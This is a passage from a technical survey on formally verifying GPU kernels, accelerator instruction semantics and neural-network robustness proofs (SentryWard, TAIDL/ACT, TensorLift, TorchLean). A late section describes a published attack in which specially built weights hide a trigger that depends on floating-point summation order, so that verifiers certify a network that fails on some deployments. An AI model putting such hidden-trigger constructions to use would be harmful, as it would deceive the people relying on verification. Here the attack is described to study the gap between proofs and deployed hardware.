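announce B           (0, 16384)    A finishes           (0, 0)
A finishes           (0, 8192)       phase completes, reset to (1, 0)
B finishes           (0, 0)        consumer reads A and B
  phase completes                  announce B           (1, 8192)
consumer reads A and B             B finishes           (1, 0)
```

On the right, the consumer reads tile B before the copy has written it. The result depends on whether the copy of A finishes before the producer's next announcement, so a test may never trigger the bug. If the producer announces all 16,384 elements at once, the counter cannot reach zero until both copies finish.

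### One graph for every schedule

A kernel has far too many possible schedules to check one by one, so SentryWard simulates a single run and then checks whether its synchronization would be the same in every other run. This extends the method of WEFT, a 2015 tool for older barriers whose counters only go down.

SentryWard builds a graph from the simulated run. Its nodes are events, such as starting a copy, finishing it or updating an mbarrier, and its arrows show which events must come before others. Some arrows come from the program itself. SentryWard also adds a node for each completed phase, with arrows into the node from every update in that phase and arrows out of it to every thread's return from waiting for the phase.

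These added arrows are only a guess at first, since an update might fall into a different phase in another run. SentryWard accepts them if the graph passes four checks:

- Every mbarrier is initialized before any thread uses it.
- All updates of one phase come before all updates of the next.
- No wait can confuse two phases. This is a danger because many waits specify only whether the phase number is odd or even.
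- No phase can complete before all its updates have happened.

SentryWard's last check covers every group of updates that could happen first. In the faulty example, "arrive, announce A" and "A finishes" form one such group. Together they bring both counters to zero although two updates are missing, so the kernel fails the check. A phase can have exponentially many such groups, so SentryWard uses a minimum-cut algorithm for graphs to find a dangerous one without listing them all.

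The proof that these checks suffice is by induction on the events of a run. Suppose every update so far has fallen into the same phase as in the simulated run, and the next update, u, was in phase 5 of the simulated run. By the second check, all updates of phase 4 have already happened, so phase 4 is complete. By the fourth check, phase 5 cannot be complete, because u is still missing. Therefore u falls into phase 5 in this run too. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a kernel whose phases are the same in every run always passes. For kernels that pass, the graph's arrows hold under every schedule.

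The graph also reveals bugs in which the barriers themselves work correctly. In one example, a tensor core writes the product of two matrices to an accumulator, and all the threads then copy it to global memory. An mbarrier signals when the tensor core has finished, but the programmer forgets to make the threads wait for it:

| The threads read first | The tensor core writes first |
|---|---|
| multiplication starts | multiplication starts |
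| threads read the accumulator, too early | tensor core writes the accumulator |
| tensor core writes the accumulator | mbarrier phase completes |
| mbarrier phase completes | threads read the correct result |

The mbarrier goes through the same phases in both cases, so the kernel passes all four checks. But the only path in the graph from the tensor core's write to the threads' reads would have gone through the missing wait. The write and the reads access the same memory and nothing orders them, so SentryWard reports a race.

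SentryWard also checks that no operation uses tensor memory, Blackwell's memory for accumulators, after the program has released it. If the kernel passes, each load has the same source under every schedule. Like Volta, SentryWard can then replace loads with the stored formulas and compare the result with a reference, usually written in PyTorch. It represents long sums compactly, without writing out every term. For a matrix product that a kernel computes in slices of 64, it checks that k = 64i + j covers every index k exactly once.

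Like Volta, SentryWard requires control flow that does not depend on tensor values, and it checks one set of tensor sizes at a time. It accepts addresses that depend on loaded values, such as entries in a page table, if the user states what values they can take. It assumes that every write becomes visible immediately, so it would not detect a missing fence that the PTX memory axioms require.

### What SentryWard found

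Wu and colleagues ran SentryWard on 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, all for Blackwell GPUs. SentryWard verified 105, in a median of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Of the remaining 20 configurations, 17 used unsupported control flow and one exceeded the analysis budget. SentryWard could not prove the last two equal to their references, and manual inspection showed that both configurations were wrong for some permitted inputs.

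Ten of the 64 flagged configurations are variants of FlashAttention's forward kernel with the same problem, so there are fewer than 64 separate bugs. Some of the problems are harmless with current compilers. In one CUTLASS example, the program may release tensor memory before a load from it has finished. The CUDA 13.2 compiler happens to insert the missing wait, so adding it to the source does not change the compiled code.

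Other findings led the developers to fix their code, including these:

| Library | Problem | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CUTLASS | A kernel releases tensor memory repeatedly, while threads still read it | Wait for all readers, then release it from one warp |
| FlashMLA | Threads reuse a buffer before their partners have read it | Add a barrier |
| FlashInfer | All threads of a warp write to a slot that one of them may still need to read | Let only one thread write |
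| vLLM | One thread overwrites temporary data before others have read it | Synchronize the warp first |

The FlashMLA kernel had passed all 1,534 of its test cases on a B200. When Wu and colleagues added a delay before the partner warps' final read, 637 cases gave wrong outputs. With the new barrier, all 1,534 passed despite the delay.

The SentryWard paper also uses the checker to remove unnecessary synchronization, deleting one operation at a time and keeping each deletion if the kernel still passes. This eliminated 37.7% of the synchronization points executed by 95 kernels. Running time fell by a median of only 1.0% across the 83 kernels that changed, although one kernel became 15% faster. This use is riskier than finding bugs, because if the model omits a reason for a barrier, removing that barrier breaks a working kernel.

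### Automatic checks and written proofs

Kuiper, the language developed by Martínez and colleagues, can prove results about many matrix sizes and layouts at once. It uses dependent types, which can contain values. For example, a matrix's type includes its dimensions, and a thread number's type includes its upper limit.

Kuiper combines these types with separation logic. The statement a ↦ v means that a thread owns the memory at address a and that it contains v. P ∗ Q means that P and Q describe separate pieces of memory. If two threads own separate pieces, neither can disturb the other, so one can prove each thread correct on its own:

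from {P₁} c₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} c₂ {Q₂}, conclude {P₁ ∗ P₂} c₁ ∥ c₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}.

Threads exchange ownership at a barrier. The programmer must prove that the pieces of ownership the threads give up cover all the pieces they receive.

The programmer must therefore write the kernel in Kuiper and supply the specifications and loop invariants, whereas Volta and SentryWard work on existing PTX. Kuiper also does not prove that a kernel avoids deadlock, which both automatic tools do for the kernels they accept. ProofWright, by Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, tries to reduce the manual work. According to Wu and colleagues, it uses language models to write annotations and proofs for CUDA kernels, then checks them with VerCors and Rocq.

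Each of these systems also needs a definition of "the same result". Browne and colleagues use float32 values but treat the exponential as an unknown function, so they could not prove the two softmax kernels above equivalent, which requires e^(x − m) = eˣ/eᵐ. Volta classifies the kernels as equivalent because they compute the same function over the real numbers, although only the FlashAttention version avoids overflow in float32.

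### What real arithmetic hides

Even a change in the order of a sum can give two kernels different outputs although a checker has proved them equal. Suppose both add four float32 numbers, 2²⁴, 1, −2²⁴ and 1. One kernel adds neighbours first, and the other first adds numbers that are two places apart:

(2²⁴ + 1) + (−2²⁴ + 1) = 2²⁴ + (−2²⁴ + 1) = 1

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + (1 + 1) = 0 + 2 = 2

In the first line, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Both kernels compute x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ in real arithmetic, so the proof of equivalence is valid, but it does not show that the outputs are bitwise equal or even close.

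Volta also treats a conversion between floating-point formats as if it changed nothing. A kernel that adds up 4,096 ones in float16 stops at 2,048, because 2,049 is halfway between two float16 values and rounds back down. Volta's rules make this kernel equivalent to one that uses float32 and returns 4,096. Because Volta uses real arithmetic, it also ignores the loss of bits that tensor cores cut off during addition.

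Driscoll and colleagues reply that a checker for exact floating-point equality would reject many good kernels, because most optimizations reorder arithmetic. They also argue that worst-case error bounds don't help much, since contrived inputs make them huge. Tests usually allow small differences because of this reordering, but the tolerance can hide real bugs. For example, if a kernel omits a step that clips large values, its outputs on some test inputs may still be close enough to pass. A comparison in real arithmetic ignores rounding but still detects the missing step.

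A checker can find synchronization and indexing bugs without modelling rounding. In the kernels that Volta and SentryWard accept, tensor values do not affect which branches a thread takes or which barriers it reaches, so rounding cannot affect these either. All four fixes in the table above concern the order of memory operations, and SentryWard found the underlying bugs without doing arithmetic on tensor values.

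The same reasoning shows that a kernel returns the same bits on every run if every load has the same source under every schedule and each instruction always returns the same output for the same inputs. This argument uses no property of real numbers, so it also holds for rounded arithmetic. It applies to repeated runs of one compiled kernel on one type of GPU. Tensor cores on another GPU generation may round the same sums differently.

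## AI accelerators other than GPUs: writing or extracting instruction semantics

Volta and SentryWard can start from PTX, which NVIDIA documents in a public manual. Many other AI accelerators have no comparable manual. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that information about what their instructions do is scattered across hardware source code, informal documentation and the designers' own knowledge. To prove anything about a program on such a chip, someone must first write down what the chip's instructions do or extract this from the hardware design.

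### Commands instead of instructions

A processor typically controls a separate accelerator by reading and writing special memory addresses. One store may set the length of the input, and another may start a computation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)*, point out that the processor's ISA describes both as plain stores. The ISA does not cover the computation that the second store starts, the accelerator's accesses to shared memory, or the interrupt the accelerator may send when it finishes.

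Accelerators also have no standard interface. *Compiler and Hardware Co-Design for Accelerator Architectures* (2026) contrasts SNAX, in which RISC-V cores set control registers, with EAAC, whose hardware units signal each other directly through semaphores. *A Hardware-Software Blueprint for Flexible Deep Learning Specialization* (2018) presents VTA, an accelerator with one instruction set for scheduling large tasks and another for low-level microcode.

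Such commands are hard to interpret one at a time because their effects depend on earlier commands. To multiply large matrices on Gemmini, an open-source accelerator from Berkeley, a program sets configuration registers, copies 16 × 16 tiles into an on-chip memory called a scratchpad, loads a tile into the multiplier array, starts the multiplication and copies the result out. The effect of a copy depends on the row spacing that an earlier command stored in a register. The program also has to keep track of what is in the scratchpad, since it is not a cache. Gemmini's semantics are spread over prose documentation, the hardware source code and a hand-written simulator.

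The hardware source code is precise, but Huang and colleagues consider it a poor specification. It describes every clock cycle, including behaviour that software cannot see, and it is too detailed to analyse at scale.

### A state update for every command

An Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA) instead treats each command at the interface as an instruction. It is a tuple ⟨S, I, W, V, F, D, N⟩. S is the software-visible state that persists between commands, such as registers and memory. I gives its initial values, and W contains the inputs at the interface. The function V determines whether the inputs form a command, F extracts the command's bits, and the functions in D identify the instruction. For each instruction i, a function Nᵢ in N maps the old state and the inputs to the new state.

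Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an encryption accelerator. Software first stores the data's address, its length and the key in registers, using a separate command for each. Storing 1 to address 0xFF00 is then the instruction START_ENCRYPT, which changes memory to

Mem′ = encrypt(Mem, Addr, Length, Key, Ctr),

where Ctr is a counter that the encryption uses. This update does not depend on how many cycles the circuit needs. If the intermediate steps matter, the model can divide the instruction into child instructions that load a block, encrypt it and store the result.

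A verification tool can check a hardware design one instruction at a time when each instruction has its own update function. Huang and colleagues checked several accelerators this way, as well as Rocket, a RISC-V processor in which they found a bug.

Xing, Huang and colleagues applied the method to PTX in *A Formal Instruction-Level GPU Model for Scalable Verification* (2018). They wrote a partial model and used a synthesis tool to fill the gaps. The tool chose register values, ran the instruction on an NVIDIA Tesla K20 and used the results to complete the model.

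The 2018 model treats floating-point operations as unknown functions and allows an ordinary load to return any value. Koska and colleagues also start with arbitrary loaded values, but then use memory axioms to exclude the impossible ones. The 2018 model has no such axioms, so it does not constrain loaded values enough to prove that a kernel multiplies matrices correctly.

It is more useful for finding data races, because the extra values can cause false alarms but cannot hide a race. The race checker was right on all 57 small test kernels. On 15 larger ones, it reported races in four, passed nine, raised one false alarm and ran out of time on one. One of the races came from a lock without fences, the same mistake as in *CUDA by Example*. By default the checker unrolls each loop only five times, so it can miss a race that needs more iterations.

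*Application-level Validation of Accelerator Designs Using a Formal Software/Hardware Interface* (2024) presents 3LA, which uses ILAs to test accelerators on whole applications. Its compiler assigns parts of a neural network to the accelerator, and simulators generated from the ILAs run the resulting commands. The case studies found a previously unknown flaw in a recently published accelerator and helped to fix it. The results cover only the inputs tested.

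*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) uses the 3LA models in proofs about how a compiler translates operations into commands for two of 3LA's accelerators, FlexASR for speech recognition and HLSCNN for convolutions. While verifying HLSCNN's convolution, the researchers noticed a hardware flag, never used by 3LA's translation, that adds new outputs to previous results.

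### TAIDL: instructions as tensor operations

ILAs describe instructions in terms of individual values and array elements, which is cumbersome when one instruction multiplies whole matrices. *TAIDL* (Jain, Frigo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a language that describes instructions as operations on tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions). The operations come from XLA, a widely used machine-learning compiler.

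Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues then built ACT, described in *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2026). ACT takes a TAIDL description and generates a compiler backend, the part of a compiler that produces instructions for a particular machine.

They explain TAIDL with a hypothetical accelerator. It has a global memory d₀, a scratchpad d₁ and a smaller buffer d₂. The scratchpad has 128 rows of 64 bfloat16 numbers each. The instruction `load_rm` copies n rows from global memory to the scratchpad, and n may be at most 128. For example:

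```
load_rm(n = 4, addr_in = 0, addr_out = 2)

read      d0, bytes 0 to 511     512 separate bytes
reshape                          4 rows of 64 byte pairs
convert                          4 rows of 64 bfloat16 numbers
write     d1, rows 2 to 5
```

Each row takes 64 × 2 = 128 bytes, so four rows take 512. The conversion reinterprets each pair of bytes as one number without changing any bits. For instance, the first number in row 3 comes from bytes 128 and 129. The instruction leaves d₀, d₂ and the other rows of d₁ unchanged.

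The accelerator's matrix instruction, `gemm`, has the same structure. It reads two matrices from on-chip memory, calculates dot(x₁, x₂) and writes the product back.

### What ACT means by correct code

ACT takes as input a kernel G written as a graph of tensor operations, such as softmax(QKᵀ)V on 64 × 64 tiles. It outputs a list of instructions A and any constants they need.

At the start, global memory contains the bytes of the inputs X, then space for the output, then the constants. The rest of the memory state M is arbitrary. The accelerator runs the instructions of A one after another. A is equivalent to G if, for every M and X,

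final(A, M, X) ≡ bytes(X) followed by bytes(G(X)),

where "final" means the final contents of the input and output regions. A must therefore leave its inputs intact, but it may use the rest of memory freely.

The sign ≡ means that XLA's rewrite rules can transform one side into the other. ACT uses more than 175 such rules as axioms, including one that replaces a slice of a slice with a single slice. An earlier project, TensorRight, verified 115 of the rules. If one of the others were wrong, ACT could accept incorrect code as equivalent.

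Jain and colleagues define two properties of a compiler backend:

- It is sound if any code it produces for G is equivalent to G.
- It is complete if it produces code for G whenever some equivalent code exists.

They prove that ACT's algorithm is sound and complete, but also that no sound and complete algorithm can always finish. For any program P, one can define an accelerator whose only instruction runs P for k steps, where k is a parameter of the instruction. If P has stopped by then, the instruction returns its input unchanged, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the compiler must generate code that returns its input unchanged. Such code exists only if P eventually stops, so a sound and complete compiler that always finished would decide whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible.

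In practice, ACT uses a timeout. The timeout could also end the search before ACT finds equivalent code that does exist, so the completeness theorem applies only without a time limit.

The generated backend first combines XLA's rules with rules derived from the TAIDL description to find instructions that compute G. A constraint solver then assigns memory addresses so that no value overwrites another that the program still needs. If the solver finds no valid assignment, the backend tries different instructions.

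Jain and colleagues generated backends for AWS Trainium, Intel AMX, Google's TPUv1, Gemmini, two other research designs (FEATHER and EVA) and the hypothetical accelerator. Three had public software for comparison:

| Accelerator | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Trainium | AWS's compiler, neuronx-cc | Compiled all 1,055 test kernels, 2.3 times as many as neuronx-cc |
| Intel AMX | Intel's oneDNN library | Same speed on five kernels |
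| Gemmini | Hand-tuned Exo library | As fast or up to 1.30 times as fast on six matrix shapes |

The two compilers produced equally fast code for the Trainium kernels that both handled. In some of its failures, AWS's compiler, neuronx-cc, produced wrong results because it did not initialize certain constants. AWS has acknowledged the problems.

### TensorLift: semantics from the hardware source

ACT's guarantee depends on the TAIDL description, which an expert may need weeks to write. TensorLift tries to extract it from the source code of the hardware, in three stages:

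1. An existing tool, autoGenILA, follows each instruction through the circuit. For each piece of persistent state, it derives a formula for the new value in terms of the old state and the inputs.
2. Eight passes look for tensor operations in these formulas. They simplify bit manipulations, find multiplications followed by additions, combine chains of these into loops and label loops that compute dot products.
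3. Fixed templates turn the labels into a TAIDL description.

For one of Gemmini's multiplier units, the first stage produces 686 lines, many of which only copy sign bits. The second stage reduces them to 49, of which 17 express the computation. Control logic shrinks much less because it contains few tensor operations. Across all files, the line count falls by only 26.2%.

Gao and colleagues tried TensorLift on Gemmini and VTA, both with 8-bit integer inputs. TensorLift produced descriptions of all the hardware instructions of both designs, and its description of Gemmini included features that a hand-written one lacked. Gemmini has three sets of registers for copying data, each with its own row spacing. The hand-written description had only one shared set, so it would incorrectly simulate a program that loads two matrices with different spacings. It also left out Gemmini's pooling hardware,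 which takes the maximum over groups of values.

Gao and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check the output of the second stage. They proved that the simplified formula for Gemmini's multiplier unit agrees with autoGenILA's formula on all 2⁶⁰ possible inputs. They also proved results for Gemmini's copying and for 13 parts of VTA, but only tested pooling, convolutions and longer copy sequences against a simulator.

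These proofs cover particular formulas from two accelerators, not the lifting passes in general. They also assume that autoGenILA represents the hardware correctly. The third stage, which writes the TAIDL description, has not been proved correct.

That gap could matter for overflow. When the hardware shortens a number and then extends it again, TensorLift labels the pattern as saturation, which the templates can express as a clamp. But shortening normally discards the high bits, whereas clamping returns the nearest value in range. Shortening 200 to a signed 8-bit number gives −56, while clamping it gives 127. The two operations agree only when the number fits. The Z3 proof for the multiplier unit covers the formula with shortening, so it would not justify a clamp unless something else rules out overflow.

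The extracted description was still good enough to generate a working compiler backend. After Gao and colleagues extended ACT, the code it generated for Gemmini ran at 0.981 to 1.049 times the speed of hand-written kernels on seven benchmarks, including ResNet-50.

### Rounding and the order of addition

TAIDL descriptions specify shapes, number formats, data movement and operators. However, the dot(x₁, x₂) in the description of `gemm` does not specify the order of addition or the width of the accumulator. For tensor cores, researchers had to determine these details by testing.

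ACT's equivalence can hide the same details. If the axioms include a rule that splits a long dot product into two shorter ones and adds the results, ACT treats the two versions as equivalent even when they return different bits.

The hypothetical accelerator's softmax instruction has a related problem. Its description specifies eˣ divided by the sum of the exponentials, without first subtracting the maximum from the inputs. A chip that subtracted the maximum to prevent overflow would compute the same function over the real numbers, but its floating-point outputs could differ, so a proof about the actual outputs would have to model the method the chip uses.

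Integer addition involves no rounding, but the order of operations can still change the result if the hardware clamps intermediate results. In signed 8-bit arithmetic with clamping after every operation, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. If the hardware discards the high bits instead, both orders give 100.

### Engines that run at the same time

ACT's definition of equivalence assumes that instructions run one after another. But on Trainium, separate engines for matrix, vector and scalar operations run at the same time, each with its own instruction stream. *A Barrier-Free Synchronization Algorithm for Multi-Engine AI Accelerators* (Sung, Shyamsunder et al., 2026) describes how the compiler coordinates these engines with semaphores, which are shared counters that increase when instructions finish. An instruction can wait until a counter reaches a given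 value.

Choosing that value is harder in a loop, because the same instruction finishes many times. Suppose an engine runs N instructions in each iteration, and each adds 1 to the loop's semaphore when it finishes. After the Kth instruction has finished in iteration r, the semaphore has reached

N·r − (N − K).

With two instructions per iteration, the first one finishes its third run when the counter reaches 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Another engine that needs the result must wait until the counter reaches 5, because at 4 it could read old data.

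The number of iterations may not be known until the program runs, so Sung and colleagues' algorithm calculates these values at run time. They proved in about 15,000 lines of Lean that the algorithm lets each instruction start exactly when its dependencies allow. On a Trainium 2 chip, the algorithm reduced the running time of machine-learning kernels by 10–45% compared with stopping all engines after every iteration.

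The proof covers only the order of instructions, not what they compute. It takes the list of dependencies as given, so it would not detect a missing one. It also assumes that the Lean model matches the hardware.

TAIDL could supply some of the missing information, because it specifies which memory each instruction reads and writes. One could derive the dependencies from these addresses and try to prove that every order the semaphores allow gives the same result as running the instructions one by one. Determining the output bits would still require a model of the arithmetic.

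### What the makers of commercial accelerators publish

Google documents the meaning of XLA's tensor operations, as Jain and colleagues note, but these operations are the compiler's input, not the TPU's machine instructions. Jain and colleagues knew of no public compiler backend or expert-written kernel library for the original TPU that they could compare with ACT's backend.

Jain and colleagues describe AWS's Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) as a virtual instruction set for Trainium and model it in TAIDL. Sung and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, instead use the lower-level Neuron ISA and had to translate NKI kernels into it. A proof about an NKI program would therefore also have to cover this translation, much as a proof about a PTX program depends on ptxas. Sung and colleagues give formal rules for how Trainium's engines synchronize, but they do not define what the individual compute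 instructions do.

Intel's Intrinsics Guide describes instructions in pseudocode with loops and conditions. This is closer to an instruction semantics than a list of compiler operations is, but someone still has to translate it into a formal language. Jain and colleagues described AMX, Intel's matrix instructions, in TAIDL, including the rearrangement of data inside its registers.

Formal models of the hardware itself are much rarer. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* reports that, to its authors' knowledge, only 3LA provides open-source hardware semantics for machine-learning accelerators. These semantics cover FlexASR, HLSCNN and VTA, but not Trainium, the TPU or AMX.

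## TorchLean: theorems about networks and where they stop

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean framework for stating and proving claims about whole networks, such as robustness, whereas instruction semantics describe what a chip does with one command. Three of the six researchers also wrote FloatLib.

Researchers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to a file format such as ONNX and give the file to a verifier, which interprets it by its own rules. Both the export and the interpretation can change what the network computes. For example, some exporters record only the operations from one run and miss a branch that the run didn't take. The verifier may then prove a property of a network that differs from the trained one. TorchLean avoids this by using the same definition of the network for execution and proof.

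### One graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean represents a network as a graph. Each node names an operation, the earlier nodes that supply its inputs and the shape of its result. This is a single layer:

```
node 0   input    x
node 1   linear   Wx + b           uses node 0
node 2   relu     max(0, Wx + b)   uses node 1
```

A node can only use the outputs of lower-numbered nodes, so evaluating the nodes in order always works. The meaning of a graph G is a function ⟦G⟧ from inputs to outputs, and this function depends on the type of number used. The same graph can run on real numbers, 32-bit floats or intervals.

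A theorem about the graph therefore has to specify the number type. Even a single neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the numbers from the first section, returns 1 in real arithmetic but may return 0 in float32.

Users write models much as they would in PyTorch, and TorchLean either runs them directly or translates them into graphs. George and colleagues prove that the translation preserves the result for a restricted class of programs without training steps, but not yet for arbitrary programs. They also prove that backpropagation computes a network's gradients correctly in real arithmetic. TorchLean imports networks from ONNX files through an unverified Python script.

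### Two models of 32-bit arithmetic

TorchLean has two models of float32 because one is easier to run and the other is easier to use in proofs. The executable model, IEEE32Exec, is a Lean program that works on bit patterns, including those for signed zeros, subnormals, infinities and NaNs. The proof model, FP32, calculates each operation exactly in real numbers and then rounds the result. It has no infinities or NaNs.

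FP32 makes it possible to follow rounding errors through a graph. Suppose two computed values u₁ and u₂ differ from the exact values v₁ and v₂ by at most ε₁ and ε₂. Then

|R(u₁ + u₂) − (v₁ + v₂)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ½ ulp(u₁ + u₂),

where R rounds to float32. The first two terms are the errors that the inputs already had, and the last is the new rounding error. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, adds no error. Applying such a rule at every node gives an error bound for the whole graph.

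A theorem like the one in FloatLib shows that IEEE32Exec returns the same numbers as FP32 if the inputs and all results are finite. It covers the four basic operations, square roots, minima, maxima, and expressions built from them. An error bound proved in FP32 therefore also applies to the bits that IEEE32Exec returns, as long as nothing overflows.

The theorem does not cover exponentials. FP32 rounds the exact value of eˣ, but IEEE32Exec uses a fixed approximation, so their results may differ in the last bits. A proof about softmax outputs would need a separate error bound for that approximation.

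IEEE32Exec is also very slow. In one experiment, a step that refined a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. Large networks therefore have to run in native code.

### Following one robustness bound

One of the paper's examples is a classifier for handwritten digits. It has a single linear layer, which turns the 64 pixels of an image into ten scores, one per digit. The classifier gets 349 of 360 test images right, and a Lean checker certifies 318 as robust at ε = 0.02. For an image x₀ that the network assigns to class y, the certified statement is:

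*For every x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most 0.02, class y has the highest score.*

There are too many such images to test, so the proof uses intervals. If the inputs lie between l and u, the scores Wx + b lie between

W⁺l − W⁻u + b and W⁺u − W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the absolute values of the negative ones. As a small example, take two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.25 and two classes with scores 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂:

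| | Score at x₀ | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Class 2 | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

The lowest possible score of class 1 is above the highest possible score of class 2, so class 1 always scores higher. This test can fail to certify robust images because it bounds each score separately, although both depend on the same pixels. Some of the 42 digit images without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

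An external program can calculate the bounds, because Lean recalculates them before accepting any. George and colleagues prove by induction over the graph that if every node's interval follows from the intervals of its inputs, every node's value lies in its interval. Together with the comparison of scores, this proves the robustness statement for ⟦G⟧.

The checker's own arithmetic can also round. If it adds 2²⁴ and 1 in ordinary float32, both ends of the interval become 2²⁴, and the true sum lies outside. Rounding the lower end down and the upper end up gives the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, which contains the true sum. TorchLean has intervals of this kind, built on IEEE32Exec, with a proof for each operation. But the paper does not specify which type of number the digits checker used. On a different benchmark, the checker used Lean's native 64-bit floats, which had no definition in Lean's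 logic at the time.

Bounds that are correct for real numbers still have to be extended to float32. If rounding changes each score by at most δ, class y still wins when its lowest score exceeds every other class's highest score by more than 2δ. In the two-pixel example, the gap is 0.90 and δ is less than 10⁻⁶. FP32 provides the rules for calculating δ, and the link theorem extends the result to IEEE32Exec. George and colleagues do not report a value of δ for the digits classifier.

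### Where native code takes over

If someone runs the classifier through TorchLean's GPU backend, Lean calls an external function, which passes the matrix product to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. This function is opaque to Lean's logic, as floats used to be. A theorem about the GPU's output therefore needs an extra hypothesis:

gpu_matmul(A, B) ≈ ⟦matmul⟧(A, B).

The right-hand side is the product in the 32-bit semantics. The sign ≈ can mean equal bits or agreement within a stated tolerance. TorchLean's developers test this agreement and have not proved it. The hypothesis includes several assumptions:

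- The C code around the kernel passes the right buffers, with the expected shapes, number formats and memory layout.
- Whichever kernel the library selects really does multiply the matrices.
- The rounding mode, the treatment of subnormals and the use of fused multiply-adds match the model.
- The GPU adds in the model's order, or the tolerance covers any other order it may use.
- The compiler, the driver and the chip work correctly.

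TorchLean has a similar hypothesis for native float32 code, with separate conditions for addition, multiplication and ReLU. Those conditions would not be enough for a GPU matrix product, because they don't cover the order of the additions or the arithmetic of tensor cores.

TorchLean also includes a theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention. In the paper's simplified listing, the definition of FlashAttention ignores the tile sizes and calls ordinary attention, so the two are equal by definition. The theorem does not cover the CUDA kernel, which is a separate program that the developers only test.

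### A network that changes when deployed

Szász and colleagues show what can go wrong when the order of additions differs from the one a verifier assumes. They started with a network for handwritten digits that has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. They then added a detector neuron that calculates

2/512 + 2/512 + … + 2/512 + ω − ω,

with 512 copies of 2/512. For float32, ω is 2²⁴. From left to right, the small terms add up to 2, and float32 can represent ω + 2 exactly, so the neuron returns 2. If ω comes first, each 2/512 is too small to change it, and the neuron returns 0. They wired the network so that it behaves normally if the neuron returns 2 and gives wrong answers if it returns 0.

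This network ran in eight environments, each combining a software library (PyTorch or Flux), a processor (CPU or GPU) and a batch size (one or ten images). In seven of them, it classified 98.11% of the test images correctly. With Flux on the GPU and one image at a time, accuracy fell to 0.11%.

Interval arithmetic may not reveal this. When the neuron is evaluated from left to right, every intermediate result is exact, so its interval contains only 2. Of ten verifier configurations, six certified at least one of the first 100 test images. The other four certified none, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck, because no theorem guarantees that those verifiers cover every order of evaluation.

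Two other designs misled all ten configurations. One detects precision with the sum ω + 1 − ω, which is 0 in 32-bit and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic when ω is 2²⁴. Its accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other. The other design adds 512 ones before ω and −ω. Very few summation orders activate it, and none of the eight environments activated it.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* describes an earlier attack that also used specially constructed weights to mislead a verifier. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack requires the verifier and the deployed network to use different precisions, whereas theirs can work through the order of additions alone. Both attacks require someone to insert the weights, so the results don't measure how often ordinary networks fail.

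A TorchLean theorem about the network with 512 copies of 2/512 could be correct for left-to-right addition but not apply to the GPU where accuracy collapsed, because that GPU adds in a different order. TorchLean makes the assumption about order explicit, but someone still has to show that it holds.

One solution is to fix the order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are reliable if they are computed with the same order and precision as the deployed network. They also show that if the order can vary, checking a few obvious orders, such as largest to smallest, is not enough. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

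A general error bound avoids that search. For n numbers, every order gives a result within about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

of the exact sum, where u is the unit roundoff. For the detector neuron this is about 1,026, so the bound would correctly warn that 0 is possible. The bound is large because ω is. For weights and inputs of ordinary size, it is usually much smaller.

### The missing theorem

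To apply a network theorem to a real GPU, we need to know that the GPU only returns values that the graph semantics allows. Let S(x) be the set of outputs allowed for the input x, and let B(K, x) be the set of outputs that the deployed kernels K can return on the chip. The missing theorem is:

*For every permitted input x, every run of K finishes, and B(K, x) ⊆ S(x).*

This is refinement plus termination, so if every output in S(x) gives the same class, the GPU's output gives that class too. With IEEE32Exec as the semantics, S(x) contains a single output, which the kernels must match bit for bit. If S(x) allows a tolerance, more kernels qualify, but the network theorem has to hold for every output within that tolerance. Each layer's error enters the next layer, so the tolerances must be propagated by the same rules as rounding error.

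A proof would need results about all of these:

- The kernels: each one must finish and write a value that the semantics allows, with rounding included. The proof must cover every variant the library may select. For kernels written in CUDA C++, it must also cover the compiler that produces the PTX.
- The assembler: the SASS that ptxas produces must refine the PTX, and the PTX must be free of undefined behaviour.
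- The chip: each instruction must return the bits in the model, and memory must follow the model's rules. For tensor cores, this means proving or assuming one of the recovered models, or at least an error bound.

The kernel proofs of Koska and colleagues could supply the first of these only for a GPU that never rounds. Their FlashAttention kernel computes softmax(αQKᵀ)V, and TorchLean defines attention as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V, where d is the length of each query vector and M is a mask. With α = 1/√d and no mask, the formulas are the same, so the two theorems could be combined in real arithmetic.

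Assuming that the GPU's float32 addition returns the exact sum would not help. IEEE32Exec gives 2²⁴ for 2²⁴ + 1, so assuming that the GPU matches both IEEE32Exec and exact addition would imply 2²⁴ + 1 = 2²⁴. This contradiction would make every statement provable in Lean, including the robustness of a network that is not robust.

Rounding only the kernel's final result does not work either, because the exact answer to the three-number sum is 1, which rounding leaves unchanged. The kernel proof has to include each rounding step where it happens.

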